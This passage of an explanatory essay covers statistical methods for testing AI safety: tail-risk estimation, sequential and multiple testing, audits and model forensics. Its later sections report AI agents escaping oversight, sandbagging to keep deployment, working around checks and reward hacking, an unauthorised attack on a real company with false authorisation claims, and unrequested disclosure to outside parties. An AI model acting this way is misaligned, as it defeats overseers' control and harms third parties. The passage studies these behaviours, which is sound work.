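Developers change AI models often, and a clean record for one version may not apply to the next. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) extends the method to a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death and then receives an update. If the assessor is certain that the update is no worse, the new version needs no miles of its own. If she is 99 per cent sure, it needs 19 million, and if she is 80 per cent sure, 170 million. The last figure exceeds the 69 million that the old version needed from scratch, because her 90 per cent confidence in the design applied only to that version.

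More testing of the old version can eventually weaken the case for the new one. If the old version drives far enough without a death, the assessor concludes that it is extraordinarily safe, perhaps safer than the new version could be. She then comes to think that the update probably did harm, which she had initially thought unlikely. Zhao and colleagues also warn that a prior that is least favourable for one question, such as whether the rate is below a limit, may be too optimistic for another, such as what the expected rate is.

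Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, apply the method to a program that decides when a car should brake or otherwise intervene. The program can fail by intervening when it shouldn't or by missing a danger. If there are no failures, having two failure types makes no difference, and the earlier mileage figure still holds. But if there is one failure and the assessor knows its type, her confidence can fall to zero and stay there however many successes follow.

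If an assessor states a lowest possible rate only for failures in total, the least favourable prior can give a good program zero probability of making the particular type of mistake she observed. A single mistake of that type then proves that the program is bad. If she also states a lowest rate for each type, further successes can restore her confidence, but in one case this takes about a thousand times as many successes as an analysis that ignores the types. An assessor who counts failures without recording their type may therefore be less cautious than she thinks.

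One mistaken braking would not reasonably reduce anyone's confidence to zero. The zero result shows that the beliefs she stated were too weak to support a conclusion, and that any confidence she still feels must come from beliefs she hasn't written down. A conventional prior would have supplied those beliefs, perhaps without her noticing.

Salako and Muhammad also relax the assumption that trials are independent. If the assessor has any doubt about independence, her confidence at first rises with each success but later falls towards zero. A program that has long runs of failures can also have very long runs of successes, so a long record without failures becomes evidence of dependence rather than safety. The more certain she is that the trials are independent, the later her confidence starts to fall.

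### Asking the same question 10,000 times

An AI model's answer to a prompt is partly random, so one refusal doesn't mean it will always refuse. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. They first generated one answer to each request, using the most probable word at every step. They then sampled 10,000 answers to each request and had another AI model judge which were harmful.

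| AI model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A model may therefore give no harmful answers when sampled once per prompt, yet eventually comply with most of the requests. Some of the answers counted as harmful may have been misjudged. If the judge wrongly labelled one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, about 63 per cent of requests would appear to produce a harmful answer even if none did. The much lower figure for Olmo-3 suggests that the judge errs less often than this, at least on that model's answers, but Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judge errors affect their estimates.

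If a prompt has produced no harmful answer, sampling can't prove that one is possible, because the lower confidence limit stays at zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) finds a better lower limit by searching the tree of possible answers, where each branch is a next word with a probability given by the model. The search follows the branches that look most likely to turn harmful and adds up the probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. Any it misses could only increase the total, so the sum can't exceed the true probability, provided the judge labels harmful answers correctly. The method can therefore prove a minimum probability of harm on one prompt, but certifying that a model is safe would require an upper limit.

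### Estimating a rate without waiting for failures

The sample sizes in Kaur's analysis apply when evaluators run the model and count failures. Engineers have long had faster ways to estimate the probability of rare events, and several groups have adapted them to language models.

One is *importance sampling*, which Angell and colleagues use. They make an unsafe copy of the model by *steering* it. They record the numbers inside the model while it processes harmful and harmless examples, take the difference between the two averages, and add this difference back while the model writes an answer. The steered copy produces harmful answers much more often, so they correct for this with a weight:

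estimated rate = average of h(x) × P(x under the original model) / P(x under the steered model),

where h(x) is 1 if answer x is harmful and 0 otherwise. If the original model would give a particular harmful answer once in 100,000 attempts and the steered copy gives it once in 100, each appearance counts as a thousandth of a failure. On average the estimate is exactly right, as long as the steered copy can produce every answer that the original can. To reduce the random error, they keep the copy close to the original, for example by switching back to the original model after the first few words.

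Importance sampling gave estimates similar to those from ordinary sampling of 10,000 answers per prompt, using 5 to 10 per cent as many samples, and 500 samples were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. But the comparison left out every prompt for which ordinary sampling had found no harmful answers. A prompt with a true rate of one in a million would nearly always be left out, so the comparison provides little evidence about the method's accuracy for the rarest failures, where it would be most useful. One published estimate, for a request to Phi-4, is 5 in a trillion.

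Rewording that request raised the estimate to 1.5 in 1,000. Angell and colleagues had another AI model write 25 paraphrases of each request. The paraphrases kept the harmful meaning and used no tricks to get past the tested model's refusals, yet many changed the rate by several orders of magnitude. An accurate estimate for one prompt may therefore be a poor guide to how the model will behave with users. Angell's team did predict the highest rates among 70 per cent of the paraphrases from the other 30 per cent, but this was a fairly easy test because a random split puts versions of the same request in both groups.

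The method can also miss a kind of failure altogether. Suppose a model fails in two ways and steering makes only one of them common. A few hundred samples from the steered copy will almost certainly contain none of the other kind, so the estimate will be too low, and repeating it will give the same wrong answer. If the missed kind accounts for 99 per cent of failures, the error will be a factor of 100.

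Steering requires access to the inside of the model. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only its answers. They use *sequential Monte Carlo*, which breaks one rare event into a series of more common ones. In one experiment they estimated how often random prompts would make Claude Sonnet 4.6 write at least 20,000 tokens (words or parts of words). They started with 1,000 prompts, kept the tenth with the longest answers, and varied these to get a new set whose answers were all at least that long. They then repeated the selection:

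- a tenth of the original prompts led to answers longer than 878 tokens,
- a tenth of those passed 1,719,
- a tenth of those passed 8,118,
- and 33.5 per cent of those reached 20,000.

Multiplying these shares gives 0.000335, or about 1 in 3,000. The procedure took 3,700 prompts, and ordinary sampling with that many would have found about one such answer. Eshra and colleagues also compared the method with ordinary sampling in four other cases, with five runs each. In every case, the average of the runs fell within the 95 per cent confidence interval from ordinary sampling. Eshra and colleagues claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities these checks covered.

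Eshra and colleagues used strings of tokens generated with the help of a small language model, rather than questions a person would ask. Using a different small model changed some of the estimates by up to two orders of magnitude, and they say that the results are not rates for real use. The method also needs a score that rises gradually towards the failure. Answer length does, but if an agent behaved normally until it suddenly stole a password, there would be no rising score to select on.

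Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of ARC, the group behind mechanistic anomaly detection, estimated how often a random prompt would make small language models choose one particular rare next token. They ran each model on ordinary prompts, recorded its internal activity, fitted a distribution to that activity, and calculated how often the distribution would lead to the token. They didn't need to find a prompt that produced it, which matters if a model misbehaves only on a secret password that no search is likely to find. They checked the estimates against about four billion ordinary samples. The internal method beat ordinary sampling on the same small compute budget, but importance sampling did better than both. The internal method also depends on the fitted distribution being accurate far beyond the observed data.

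### What an error in the tail does to each criterion

An evaluator could use these methods to estimate how often acceptable models fail, then test a new model against that baseline. Any error in the estimate affects both the tail probability and the Bayes factor.

Suppose importance sampling indicates that acceptable models produce a certain serious failure once in a billion outputs, and a new model produces one in its first ten million. She expected 0.01 failures. The one alternative she considers is a rate of 1 in 10 million, which predicts one failure. Now suppose that steering missed the main way of failing, and the true baseline is 100 times higher:

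| | Estimated baseline: 1 in a billion | True baseline: 1 in 10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of at least one failure | 0.01 | 0.63 |
| Bayes factor against the baseline | 37 | 1 |

With the wrong baseline, both criteria count clearly against an acceptable model. When there are several failures, a smaller error can distort the results as much, because the estimated rate enters the calculation once for each failure. In the running example, if the true baseline were 2 in 1,000 instead of 1, the tail probability of six flags would rise from 0.0165 to 0.21, and the Bayes factor for a rate of 3 in 1,000 would fall from 13 to 1.5.

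Comparing models has an advantage when the same error affects both hypotheses. If a lenient judge misses half of all failures, whichever model produced them, the ratio of the two failure rates stays the same. So the likelihood ratio for one flagged output doesn't change, but its tail probability under the baseline is half what it should be. For a whole test, this advantage disappears once the expected number of failures is not small, because the unflagged outputs also affect the likelihood ratio.

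The evaluator can also build her doubts about the estimate into the baseline. Suppose she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that the true rate is 1 in 10 million rather than one in a billion. Averaging over the two possibilities raises the tail probability of the single failure from 0.01 to 0.07 and lowers the Bayes factor from 37 to 8. Even with an estimate of one in a trillion, her 10 per cent doubt would keep the tail probability above 0.06 and the Bayes factor below 10. To get stronger evidence from a single failure, she would have to check the estimation method, not just run it for longer.

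## Searching many behaviours and stopping when something turns up

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator chose one behaviour and a number of tasks before she began. Auditors usually try one behaviour after another, spend more time on whatever looks promising, and stop when they have something to report. To calculate a tail probability for such an audit, the evaluator would have to know what she would have done if the results had been different, and usually nobody wrote that down. A Bayes factor doesn't require this, but it requires a prior for behaviours she may have thought of only halfway through the audit.

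### Five looks at one model

Suppose our evaluator extends her test to 10,000 tasks but checks the total after every 2,000. At each check she calculates the tail probability as if she had planned to stop there, and fails the model if that probability is below 5 per cent. The table shows what happens to an acceptable model, which trips the monitor at a rate of 1 in 1,000 tasks. The last column gives the Bayes factor for a rate of 3 in 1,000 when the count is exactly at the threshold.

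| Tasks so far | Flags needed to fail | False alarm rate of this check alone | Chance of having failed by now | Bayes factor at the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 6 | 1.7% | 1.7% | 13 to 1 against the baseline |
| 4,000 | 9 | 2.1% | 3.1% | 6.6 to 1 against the baseline |
| 6,000 | 11 | 4.3% | 5.6% | 1.1 to 1 against the baseline |
| 8,000 | 14 | 3.4% | 6.7% | 1.9 to 1 for the baseline |
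| 10,000 | 16 | 4.9% | 8.4% | 11 to 1 for the baseline |

Each check has a false alarm rate of at most 5 per cent, but together the checks fail 8.4 per cent of acceptable models. The increase would be larger if flags didn't come only in whole numbers, which keeps the rate for most of the evaluator's checks well below 5 per cent. If she instead compared the average scores of two equally good models, using a two-sided test with a false alarm rate of exactly 5 per cent at each check, the overall rate would be 14 per cent with five equally spaced checks and 25 per cent with 20.

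In clinical trials, the standard remedy is to fix the number of checks in advance and use a stricter limit at each. In the comparison of average scores, a limit of about 1.6 per cent at each of five checks keeps the total chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent. This doesn't help an auditor who wants to decide as she goes whether to continue.

### Why a Bayesian can ignore the stopping rule

The Bayes factors in the table would be the same if the evaluator had planned a single check. Her decision to stop depends only on the flags she has seen, so given those flags, its probability is the same under both hypotheses and cancels out of the ratio. Many Bayesians therefore hold that she can stop whenever she likes and doesn't need to report why.

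This claim is correct if the priors are correct. Suppose an institute tests many models, and one in 11 has a fault with a rate of 3 in 1,000, so the prior odds of a fault are 1 to 10. About 57 per cent of the tests that end with a Bayes factor of 13 will be of faulty models, whatever stopping rule the institute uses.

A frequentist can also accept part of the claim. If the baseline is exactly 1 in 1,000 and the evaluator fixed her alternative before the test, the Bayes factor is the gambler's total described earlier. If she raises an alarm only when that total reaches 20, her false alarm rate is at most 5 per cent by Ville's inequality.

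The protection is weaker when the baseline includes several rates. Suppose one acceptable model in 100 trips the monitor 3 times in 1,000 because it has a harmless habit of quoting web addresses, while the rest trip it once in 1,000. The evaluator correctly averages the likelihood over both kinds and compares the result with the likelihood under a fault that also has a rate of 3 in 1,000. If she keeps testing a model with this habit, its Bayes factor will climb towards 100, so it is certain to pass 20. The 5 per cent limit still holds for acceptable models taken together, but it doesn't protect those with this habit.

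She can protect every acceptable model by setting the baseline at the highest rate she would accept, as in the earlier test against a tolerance. But this weakens the evidence from the six flags, which falls from 13 to 1.5 if that rate is 2 in 1,000.

Ville's inequality also holds only if she places each bet before she sees the result. If she adjusts the alternative at every check to match the rate observed so far, the ratio will eventually pass any threshold, even for an acceptable model, though it may take a very long time. The same is true of a prior that narrows as the sample grows, such as the one Bartlett suggested, because it changes the bet on tasks she has already run.

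A very vague prior causes a different problem. Suppose a developer compares the average scores of two versions of a model and starts by treating every possible difference as equally plausible. The 95 per cent Bayesian interval for the difference is then the same as the ordinary confidence interval. If the developer keeps testing until the interval excludes zero, it is certain to do so eventually, even if the versions are identical. A Bayesian can fairly defend Bayes' rule by replying that this prior gave "no difference" a probability of zero, which ruled out the truth from the start. But developers who use such priors for convenience will still reach the wrong conclusion.

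### The look-elsewhere effect

An evaluator who tests 20 independent behaviours at a 5 per cent false alarm rate has a 64 per cent chance of at least one false alarm about an acceptable model. If the six flags came from the most suspicious of 20 such tests, the probability of at least one result this extreme is about 28 per cent, compared with 1.65 per cent for a single test. Physicists call this the *look-elsewhere effect*. They often face it when searching for new particles, because a bump in the data could appear at any of a large range of masses.

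The usual correction for separate tests, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, called the *trials factor*. Suppose the 2,000 tasks fall into 20 kinds with 100 tasks each. The evaluator finds three flags in total, all on tasks of one kind, where she expected 0.1. The probability of at least three flags on that kind is 0.00015, which she multiplies by 20 to get a corrected p-value of 0.003.

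A Bayesian reaches a similar correction without counting tests. Suppose the alternative hypothesis is that one kind of task has a flag rate of 20 in 1,000, and that each kind is equally likely to be the affected one. The likelihood ratio for the kind with three flags is about 1,240. The average over all 20 kinds is about 62, because the other 19 contribute almost nothing. Accounting for the search therefore divides the likelihood ratio by about 20, which parallels multiplying the p-value by 20.

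In a continuous search it isn't clear what to count. If an evaluator scans 1,000 hours of an agent's records for a burst of failures, a burst that starts at noon and one that starts a minute later are almost the same hypothesis. Physicists often estimate the correction by simulating data with no signal, but their usual standard for a discovery requires more than ten million simulations. Bayer and Seljak (2020), in *The look-elsewhere effect from a unified Bayesian and frequentist perspective*, derive it from the Bayes factor instead. For one peak in the data, they approximate the Bayes factor by

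likelihood ratio at the peak × (posterior volume / prior volume).

The prior volume is the range searched, and the posterior volume is roughly the range that remains plausible after the data have located the peak. If the records locate the burst to within about an hour, the ratio of posterior to prior volume is about 1/1,000. Its inverse, 1,000, is roughly the number of distinguishable places to look and acts as the trials factor.

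The match isn't exact, because the Bayes factor also averages over the unknown size of the signal. A vague prior on the size adds a penalty unrelated to where the evaluator looked, and a narrow one may discount a large signal. Bayer and Seljak treat the size separately and construct a score they can convert into a p-value for the whole search. They report that it works well in several physics examples, including a simplified particle search, without the compute-intensive simulations. Their derivation assumes that each peak is roughly bell-shaped and that the search range is much wider than the peak.

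The two corrections can still differ when the hypotheses aren't equally plausible. If the evaluator had good reason to suspect password tasks and gave them half of her prior for a fault, three flags there would leave a Bayes factor of about 620 rather than 62. A frequentist can imitate this by assigning half of her 5 per cent limit to password tasks before the test. Both have to assign the weights before they see the flags, which is difficult in an audit where each result influences which behaviour they try next.

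### Betting against an AI model

Zhou and colleagues designed a test for audits of this kind. Developers often assemble only 10 to 50 test cases and decide which to add, and when to stop, as results come in. The average score on such hand-picked cases is a poor measure of how a model performs in general, so they test whether the model has a *failure mode*, which is a group of inputs that makes up at least a stated share of all inputs and on which the model's average score falls below a required level.

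The auditor tests two null hypotheses. The *model's null* is that there is no failure mode. If she rejects it, she has shown that one exists. The *auditor's null* is that, within a budget of m cases, her search will settle on groups where the model falls short. If she rejects it, the model has passed her audit. The two nulls can't both be true, so she can test them at the same time without correcting for testing twice.

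To test the model's null, she picks a group of inputs, draws a case from it at random and grades the answer. Her money then changes by the ratio

probability of this grade at the accuracy she bets on / probability of this grade at the required accuracy.

Suppose the model should get 85 per cent of answers right in every group, and the evaluator bets that it gets only 70 per cent right. Each wrong answer multiplies her money by 0.30/0.15, or 2, and each right answer multiplies it by 0.70/0.85, or about 0.82. She gains on average only if the true accuracy is below 85 per cent. She can therefore choose which group to test next however she likes, even on a hunch from the last answer, and stop when she has 20 times her stake.

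Her choice of bet affects how long this takes. She would typically need about nine cases in a group where the model is right 40 per cent of the time, and about 42 where it is right 70 per cent of the time. At 80 per cent she would tend to lose money, even though the model is failing, because she bet on a lower accuracy. Zhou and colleagues therefore try a version that estimates the accuracy from earlier answers before each bet. Another version divides the stake among bets that start at different times, since an auditor may need a while to find the weak group.

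Passing is harder to establish than failing, because until the auditor has used her full budget of m cases, she might still find a failure mode with the rest. Zhou and colleagues prove that before case m, no valid test can pass the model with more power than the test's false alarm rate, so the test of the auditor's null begins only at case m. They recommend a larger budget, which makes the audit stricter, for high-risk uses or less common failures.

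Even then, the model has passed only this auditor's search. A pass shows that no failure mode exists only if the auditor is strong enough that, whenever there is a failure mode, the groups she chooses eventually fall below the required level. Zhou and colleagues prove that, under this condition, the two null hypotheses become exact opposites as the budget grows without limit. Some automatic search methods meet the condition, at least in theory. An auditor who follows a fixed list of questions may not, and she could not tell this from her own results.

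In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, the result depended heavily on the auditor. They took 448 difficult science questions and simulated models that answered at least 85 per cent correctly in biology and physics but did worse in chemistry. They ran each audit 100 times, with at most 250 questions per run. An auditor who knew about the chemistry problem could reject the model's null after 15 to 25 questions. Among the auditors who had to find the problem themselves, the best used both improvements to the betting, and those who learned from earlier answers clearly beat those with fixed plans. The fixed plans often passed faulty models. These passes were mathematically correct, because the plans would not have found the failure, but a customer could easily mistake them for proof that the model was sound.

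When there was no failure mode, none of the methods reported one. Better auditors needed more questions to pass a good model because they concentrated on its weakest areas. Zhou and colleagues also audited a system that extracts information such as housing problems from clinical notes. Its accuracy ranged from 58 to 100 per cent across 28 categories, and the automatic auditor learned to sample mainly from the weak ones.

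The abstract's claim that "as few as 20 observations" can be enough therefore describes favourable cases. Chemistry was a large target, at 42 per cent of the science questions, and the fastest auditor already knew where to look. When an AI writes the test questions, the result applies to the mix of questions it produces, which may differ from what users ask.

### Discoveries that fail to replicate

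An audit may also produce a list of findings instead of a single verdict. *Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, examines AI agents that search another model for patterns of behaviour. In one task, the agent has to find dishes for which a model writes longer recipes in French than in English. It must show that the difference recurs, because a single long recipe is only an example.

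Madras and colleagues tested five methods from earlier work in which an AI agent judges for itself what it has discovered. They tried to replicate each claimed pattern with 100 new queries. False discovery rates were often between 40 and 95 per cent. Asking the target model to describe its own behaviour gave a rate of 93 per cent on the text tasks. An agent that kept a log of the answers and used it to choose further queries had lower rates, at 27 per cent on text and 53 per cent on images.

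To reduce these rates, they applied a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure for e-values, called *eBH*. Suppose the auditor tests K behaviours, wants a false discovery rate of at most α, and sorts the e-values from largest to smallest. She finds the largest k for which

k-th largest e-value ≥ K / (α × k),

and reports the k behaviours with the largest e-values. With ten behaviours and α = 0.1, the limit is 100/k:

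| Rank | e-value | Limit | Meets the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 100 | no |
| 2 | 60 | 50 | yes |
| 3 | 40 | 33 | yes |
| 4 | 9 | 25 | no |

She reports the top three, including the first, which missed its own limit.

If she reports R behaviours, each has an e-value E of at least K/(αR). Each reported behaviour that isn't real adds 1/R to the share of false discoveries, and 1/R is at most αE/K. The expected value of E is at most 1 for a behaviour that isn't real, so each such behaviour adds at most α/K on average. There are at most K of them, so the expected share of false discoveries is at most α. This proof doesn't require the tests to be independent, which is useful when an agent tests many variations of the same idea.

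Madras and colleagues used half of each method's queries to search for behaviours and the other half to run new tests of whatever the search found. With a target false discovery rate of 10 per cent, eBH brought the rates down to about that level, although a few combinations of method and task stayed above it. The researchers suspect that some of the agents' hypotheses were too poorly specified to test properly. For the same total number of queries, the methods found 36 per cent fewer true behaviours on average.

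Part of this loss arises because the auditor has to fix K in advance. If she allows for 30 behaviours and tests only ten, every limit is three times as high as it would have been with K = 10. She can't use the final count instead, because it may depend on the results. If she stops looking for new behaviours after a false alarm, K stays small and the false alarm is more likely to pass the limit.

The study's method, *DISCO*, lets her use the final count by restricting what the searching agent sees. In one version, the agent learns only whether each behaviour's e-value is low, intermediate or at least 50, and never sees the answers. It can test each behaviour up to three times, but must stop if the e-value reaches 50. Given these categories, the exact e-value of a false behaviour is independent of how many others the agent goes on to test, so the proof still works with a small correction. Another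 version shows the agent everything but can give a weaker guarantee. The guarantee that Madras and colleagues used can also fail, with an average probability of about 4 per cent for text tasks and 2 per cent for image tasks.

The table gives the average number of behaviours that passed replication. In the second row, the agent searches adaptively but uses eBH with K fixed in advance. In the last row, it reports every behaviour whose e-value reaches 10, without correcting for the number tested.

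| Method | True discoveries, text | True discoveries, images |
|---|---|---|
| Agent with a log, then eBH | 3.0 | 2.4 |
| Adaptive search, K fixed in advance | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DISCO | 7.1 | 6.9 |
| Adaptive search, no correction | 7.9 | 5.9 |

DISCO's estimated false discovery rate was about 1 per cent or lower, far below the 10 per cent limit. DISCO did poorly on one image task involving mirror symmetry, finding only about one true behaviour per run.

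The search with no correction did about as well as DISCO and also had a false discovery rate of about 1 per cent. This may be because the agents mostly proposed real behaviours. In a simulation where real behaviours were scarce, the uncorrected search exceeded the target false discovery rate at every level tested, while DISCO and eBH stayed within it. An auditor looking for serious misconduct should expect real behaviours to be similarly scarce.

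### New data for each hypothesis

A simpler safeguard is to split the data, so that an explanation suggested by one set of answers has to predict another. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) do this in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* to find out what else changes when a developer modifies a model. They group prompts by topic and give each prompt to both the original and the modified model. For each topic, an AI model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes how the two models differ. Another AI model then scores how well each answer to prompts held back from the first step fits the description, without being told which model wrote it. The description passes if the scores separate the two models. The ordinary Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits the false discovery rate to 5 per cent.

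To check the method, Pope and colleagues instructed a model to adopt one of 36 personalities. Every run recovered the personality from prompts on other subjects. They then examined three real modifications, using three sets of prompts. The table gives the average number of descriptions that passed:

| Modification | Statements about personality (135 tested) | Openings of encyclopaedia-style texts (50 tested) | Common misconceptions (15 tested) |
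|---|---|---|---|
| Training on another model's reasoning | 108 | 25 | 13 |
| Editing ten facts | 41 | 37 | 13 |
| Removing knowledge of Harry Potter | 0 | 10 | 0.7 |

The model with ten edited facts often drifted into the politics of Albania, Belarus or the Soviet Union on unrelated prompts. One of the edits was about Albania's capital. The model was also more likely to justify harm or deception. A conventional yes-or-no test had shown almost no change in its personality.

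A description that passes helps tell the models apart, but Pope and colleagues warn that some of its claims may be inaccurate. The difference between the models can also be slight. For the model without Harry Potter, the descriptions that passed had an average AUROC of 0.59, where guessing would score 0.5. The findings also depend heavily on the prompts. Personality statements alone would have suggested that this modification had no side effects, as the zero in the same row shows.

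### When real failures are very rare

Rarity can leave these tests almost unable to detect a fault, though it doesn't weaken any of their guarantees against false alarms. Pope and colleagues acknowledge that their method looks at typical answers and may miss rare failures. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a failure mode had to cover at least 5 per cent of inputs, so a pass gives no information about a fault that affects one input in a million. It also gives little information about a fault that appears in one answer in 10,000 on every kind of input, because such a fault would hardly change the average score.

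DISCO used at most 150 queries to test any one behaviour. A test of 150 queries would catch a behaviour that occurs once in 10,000 answers about 1.5 per cent of the time. These methods can find a rare failure only if the auditor or her AI agent guesses the circumstances in which it becomes common. For example, a model that steals passwords only when it believes nobody is watching may do so in half of those cases. A few dozen queries could confirm this once somebody has proposed the condition, but there is no statistical guarantee that anybody will think of it.

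Testing many unlikely behaviours takes fewer extra tasks than it may seem. If an auditor tests 10,000 behaviours and only one is real, eBH with α = 0.1 requires an e-value of 100,000 to report that one alone. If the auditor bets on a rate of 3 flags in 1,000 tasks against a baseline of 1 in 1,000, a model that does flag at the higher rate would typically take about 8,900 tasks to reach an e-value of 100,000 and about 2,300 to reach 20. The required e-value is 5,000 times as large but takes only about four times as many tasks, because each task's result multiplies the e-value.

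A low false discovery rate can still mislead people who read only the audits that report something. The rate is an average over all audits, and an audit that reports nothing counts as zero. If a model has no faults, any fault an audit reports is false, so a limit of 10 per cent allows false reports in one in ten audits of such models. Suppose an institute audits 100 models, one of which has a real fault that the audit would find 90 per cent of the time. At the limit, the institute should expect 9.9 false reports and 0.9 true ones. About 92 per cent of its reports would be false, even though the false discovery rate is within 10 per cent.

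DISCO's much lower rate in practice suggests real audits may do better than this, but its targets had many behaviours to find. A second test on new tasks before publication, like the second monitor for flagged outputs, would remove most of the false reports.

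## Telling misalignment from innocent explanations

Repeating a test can show that a finding wasn't a fluke, but it doesn't explain the finding. Suppose our evaluator has read the six flagged transcripts and confirmed that the model tried to reach a system outside the test environment. The model may have known this was forbidden, misread its instructions, or taken the exercise for a game. The tail probability is 0.0165 whichever explanation is true, so the evaluator can't use it to choose between them.

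The right remedy for a harmful action depends on its cause. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on how to investigate such actions, describes a hypothetical model that deletes the code that monitors it. If the model was confused, a filter that asks for approval before any destructive command may be enough, but if it meant to escape oversight, it would find a way around the filter. The essay calls a harmful action *misalignment* if the AI system knew the action violated the user's intent, and a *mistake* if the system didn't realise it was causing harm.

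A count of bad actions can include both misaligned behaviour and innocent mistakes. One test environment in *Propensity Inference* (2026) required the model to check transcripts for cheating and decide whether to halt a deployment. Many models recommended going ahead despite the cheating, but they had often failed to read all the transcripts. The high rate of "unsanctioned behaviour" may therefore reflect carelessness.

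### An edit on which the explanations disagree

Each of the three explanations for the six flags could produce 3 escape attempts in 1,000 tasks, so the count gives a likelihood ratio of 1 between any two of them. More tasks of the same kind wouldn't help tell them apart. The evaluator needs a situation where the explanations predict different behaviour.

She restarts each of the six flagged tasks from just before the escape attempt, sometimes after adding a line to a file the model is about to read. The table gives the probability of another attempt under each explanation. The numbers are invented.

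| Explanation | No edit | Added line: the outside system is real | Added line: the outside system is not part of the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows it is breaking the rules | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Misread its instructions | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| Takes the exercise for a game | 50% | 10% | 50% |

Without an edit, the replays are as uninformative as the original count. With the line about the task, each new attempt multiplies the odds on rule-breaking over misreading by 0.5/0.1, or 5, and each replay without an attempt multiplies them by 0.5/0.9, or 0.56. If the model tries again in three of the six replays, the likelihood ratio is

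5^3 × 0.56^3 ≈ 21.

If the model never tries again in six replays, the ratio is 34 to 1 in favour of misreading. Six replays can therefore help distinguish misreading from rule-breaking, which thousands of ordinary tasks could not. If the model tries again in three of the six, an evaluator who had thought misreading 20 times as probable as rule-breaking would consider them about equally probable. But those attempts don't distinguish rule-breaking from playing a game, so she also has to run replays with the line saying that the system is real.

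A tester could use a tail probability here, with misreading as the baseline. The probability of three or more attempts in six replays would then be 0.016, which is evidence against misreading but doesn't help the tester choose between the other two explanations.

The result depends on how well she can predict the effect of the edit. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model that misread its instructions would also overlook the new line and carry on as before. The likelihood ratio for three attempts then falls from 21 to 7, and further replays could never raise it above 10. To do better, she has to check that the model noticed the line, for example by looking for a mention of it in the model's reasoning.

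### Model forensics

Researchers have begun to investigate AI models in this way, and call this *model forensics* or *model incrimination*. The paper *Model Incrimination* uses six environments in which AI agents do something suspicious. The investigators first read the model's *chain of thought*, the reasoning it writes before it acts, for possible explanations. They then change the environment to test each explanation's predictions. Since nobody knows the true cause, they look for agreement between independent experiments.

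In one case, the model Kimi K2 Thinking had to add an automatic check to a software library and save its work, but the check blocked the save because the library contained many old errors. In 13 per cent of runs, Kimi broke its instructions by working around the check instead of fixing the errors. Its reasoning often mentioned how much work the fixes would be.

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* reports that, in follow-up tests, Kimi cheated less when there were fewer errors to fix, as we would expect if it was avoiding effort. When the investigators asked what another model ought to do, Kimi never said to leave the errors alone, though it should sometimes have said so if it had mistakenly thought that was the task. Laziness therefore explains the behaviour better than a mistake about the task.

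It was harder to establish whether Kimi knew that the user would disapprove. The investigators let it choose how much of its work a reviewer would see. If it knew, they expected it to choose a narrow review more often after cheating. It didn't, but they treat this as weak evidence of innocence because Kimi may have misunderstood the choice, suspected a test, or been willing to cheat but not to cover it up.

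The model DeepSeek R1 deliberately did badly on a mathematics test after reading that a high score would stop its deployment, often because it took the document describing this consequence as an instruction to underperform. *Model Incrimination* also studies *reward hacking*, in which a model exploits a flaw in how a task is graded, and concludes that frontier models do this strategically while weaker models don't.

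Sometimes no single explanation is right. In an earlier report, *Why did my model do that*, Aditya and Gerson gave Kimi K2.5 a funding email to improve. The company's files showed that its main client was using its product to watch an ethnic minority in Myanmar. Kimi disclosed concerns to the investors in 65 per cent of runs. Replacing the surveillance file with harmless content reduced this to zero, so the file was the trigger. Removing only the ethical content reduced the rate to 35 per cent, and it fell to about 3 per cent only when they removed several possible motives together.

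Disclosure also depended on the recipient. Kimi disclosed the problem to the company's board in 88 per cent of runs, to a regulator in 23 per cent and to its landlords in 11 per cent. A model motivated only by ethics should have varied less. An evaluator who compared "ethical concern" with "concern for investors" as rival hypotheses would have left out a mixture of motives, which fits these results best. Counting Kimi's stated reasons would also have misled her, because the motive it mentioned most often didn't have the largest effect.

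### Anthropic's investigation of its own incidents

The four incidents that Anthropic found in its 481 million transcripts are a harder case, because the models harmed real systems. Each model was doing a *capture-the-flag* exercise, in which it had to break into a target and retrieve hidden information. Each was told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had given it access.

In July 2026, Anthropic said the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed everything was simulated. It later withdrew this explanation, which had relied on what the models wrote in their reasoning. An honestly mistaken model and one looking for an excuse to continue would both have called the internet a simulation, so the statement is only weak evidence for one explanation over the other.

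Anthropic then replayed the transcripts with edits. Claude Opus 4.7 had attacked a real company that shared a name with its fictional target:

| Edit to the transcript | Replays in which Opus 4.7 acted against the company |
|---|---|
| None | 69% |
| Registration record of a business several years old | 67% |
| Banner on the company's system saying that access is not permitted | 23% |
| Note from the operator prohibiting access | 0% |

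Opus 4.7 already called the company real, so the registration record added little information and had little effect. If the model had already known that it lacked permission, the banner should have had little effect too. The fall to 23 per cent therefore suggests that it had assumed it had permission. The operator's note had a larger effect but is less informative, because a model that knowingly broke the rules might still obey a direct order.

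This doesn't make the attack an innocent mistake. When Anthropic replayed key moments, Opus 4.7 questioned its authorisation in only 1.5 per cent of runs. It usually claimed to be authorised when asked, but always conceded that it wasn't when asked who had authorised it. It could easily have worked out that it had no permission, and Anthropic calls the attack reckless.

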